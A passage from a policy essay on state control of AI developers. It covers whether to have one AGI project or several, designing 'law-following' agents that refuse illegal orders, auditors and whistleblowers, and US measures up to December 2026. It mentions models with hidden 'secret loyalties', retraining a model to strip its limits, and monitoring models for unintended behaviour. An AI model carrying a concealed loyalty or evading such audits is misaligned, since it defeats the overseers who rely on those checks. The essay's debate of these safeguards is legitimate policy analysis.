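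Democracies have also restricted quitting. From 1941, British workers in essential industries needed an official's permission to leave their jobs. A government that considered AI as urgent as a war might impose the same rule on AI developers' employees.

### One AI project or several

Aschenbrenner wants the US government to lead a single project to build the most powerful AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares one Western project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

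Companies that compete to build AGI have a reason to neglect safety, and merging them would remove much of that pressure. But competitors also scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. The government could regulate their competition without merging them. A merger's effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, or it might lead China to centralize its own efforts and speed up.

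A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, though they say they aren't experts on this.

Hadshar and Davidson's main worry about merging AI developers into one project is concentration of power. A merger would remove the rival developers who are best able to notice wrongdoing, including a secret loyalty hidden in a model, and who have a commercial reason to expose it. The public would probably have less access to advanced AI, since the project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. The project would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. The government could add checks and balances, but could later reverse them. Their best guess is that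 one project would probably be worse, although they call the whole question very unclear.

Supporters of a single project reply that every additional project adds another chance that somebody builds a dangerous system by mistake. If each project had a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one of four independent projects did. These figures are invented, and they assume that a single project would be as careful as each of the four. Much of the disagreement is about how large the risk really is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, which is lower than many people who study the subject put it. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for fewer projects.

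Forethought disputes the view that rising costs will force developers to merge anyway. It argues that if AGI earned more than twice its training cost, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Adam Thierer opposes central control on broader grounds in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership. That is a reason to be skeptical of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

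Hadshar and Davidson also describe a compromise in which the central project would do only the first, most expensive stage of training, test the result for safety, and share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. The companies would adapt and sell those models, and each could still refuse a customer. An international project could preserve a different check, because a member government might be able to object to what the others wanted. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores international projects, though the organization doesn't plan to continue most of the work.

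### Replacing the lost refusal

If AI does the work of people who might have refused orders, and the state controls the companies that build it, any refusal has to come from somewhere else, such as the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. They want to avoid "AI henchmen", agents that serve their boss loyally and ignore the law. A soldier ordered to shoot peaceful protesters may refuse because he fears prosecution, but an AI agent can't go to prison, so respect for the law has to be part of its design.

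The Department should find this easier to accept than Anthropic's two limits, since it says it wants AI only for lawful uses. The main objection is that somebody has to tell the agent what the law is. An agent helping the NSA in 2002 might have read John Yoo's opinion that the agency's surveillance program was legal. If it had deferred to Yoo, it would have helped with the surveillance. If it had rejected his opinion, it would have overruled the Justice Department because of how a private company trained it, which is what critics of developer refusals complain about.

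A law-following agent also wouldn't object to buying location data, because no statute forbids it. Such an agent would be most useful against orders to commit flagrant crimes, such as shooting protesters or arresting legislators to prevent a vote, and a coup would depend most on those orders.

Governments could also require several people to approve the most dangerous uses of AI. Nuclear weapons show how this can fall short. Two American officers have to act together to launch a missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

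The two-officer rule protects the president's control over the weapons but doesn't restrain the president. The main objection to requiring several people's consent for AI is therefore that one leader may appoint all of them. A judge or a member of Congress would be more independent but might be too slow in an emergency. That delay matters for Michael's example of a missile 90 seconds away, but much less for a surveillance program, which takes months to set up.

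Outside auditors could check whether officials had retrained a model to remove its limits, or what they had used it for. But auditors depend on the organizations they inspect. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. In a secret state project, the government would also decide which auditors got security clearances. Audits are also becoming technically harder, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits. She says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that as models get more powerful, their behavior becomes harder to explain.

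Whistleblower protection would make staff objections more useful. Rotblat could leave but couldn't explain why, whereas a protected employee could tell an investigator or legislator what was wrong and keep working. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar AI companies from retaliating against workers who report dangers or legal violations. Such a law would be weaker in classified work, where the government can revoke an employee's security clearance. Someone who loses a clearance usually loses the job, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally declined to review whether the government had good reason to revoke it. Whistleblowers also need someone independent to report to, and the recent dismissals of inspectors general make that harder to count on.

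### How far American policy had moved by December 2026

The government has used purchasing conditions forcefully against Anthropic, but its general policy on AI safety is voluntary. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most capable models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which had lost in the D.C. Circuit four days earlier.

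Each company that signed the accord agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. It also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government auditor or set a single method of testing. The accord's only statement on future regulation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

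The accord resembles licensing more than the other four forms of state control, since it covers products that the government may never buy. But it doesn't require companies to get permission to release a model, so it is weaker than all five forms and removes none of the refusals in the table.

It also does little to prevent state misuse. The controls are meant to catch models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend, such as breaking into other computers. If an agency had a model build profiles of a million Americans, an auditor could follow the accord faithfully and report no problem.

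On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic a risk. The group has 120 days, until about February 1, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On December 3 officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

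TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This coordination probably won't make it safer for them to refuse the government together. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

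Congress is considering a bill that is closer to real licensing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

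The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. Without an exception for the military, it could conflict with Trump's June memorandum, under which agencies must keep companies from disabling systems the military depends on. In early December, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final law, and Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry.

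In June, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both seemed open to some public ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent of his company in July, and in November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). But when an interviewer asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael in September whether the government should own stakes in AI companies, he answered "I hope not", BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports.

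The government already owns stakes in 41 companies by the Cato Institute's count, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest investment is a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Trump announced it in August 2025, days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign. An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), cites newly unsealed documents from a shareholder lawsuit as evidence that the White House had threatened the company.

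The terms of a government stake can matter more than its size. A small stake need not give the government any say over a product, and the Intel deal, for example, came without a board seat. But Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025 gave the government a single "golden share", which lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could require the president's consent to any change in its usage policy. The company would still be private but could not add a limit on government surveillance unless the government agreed.
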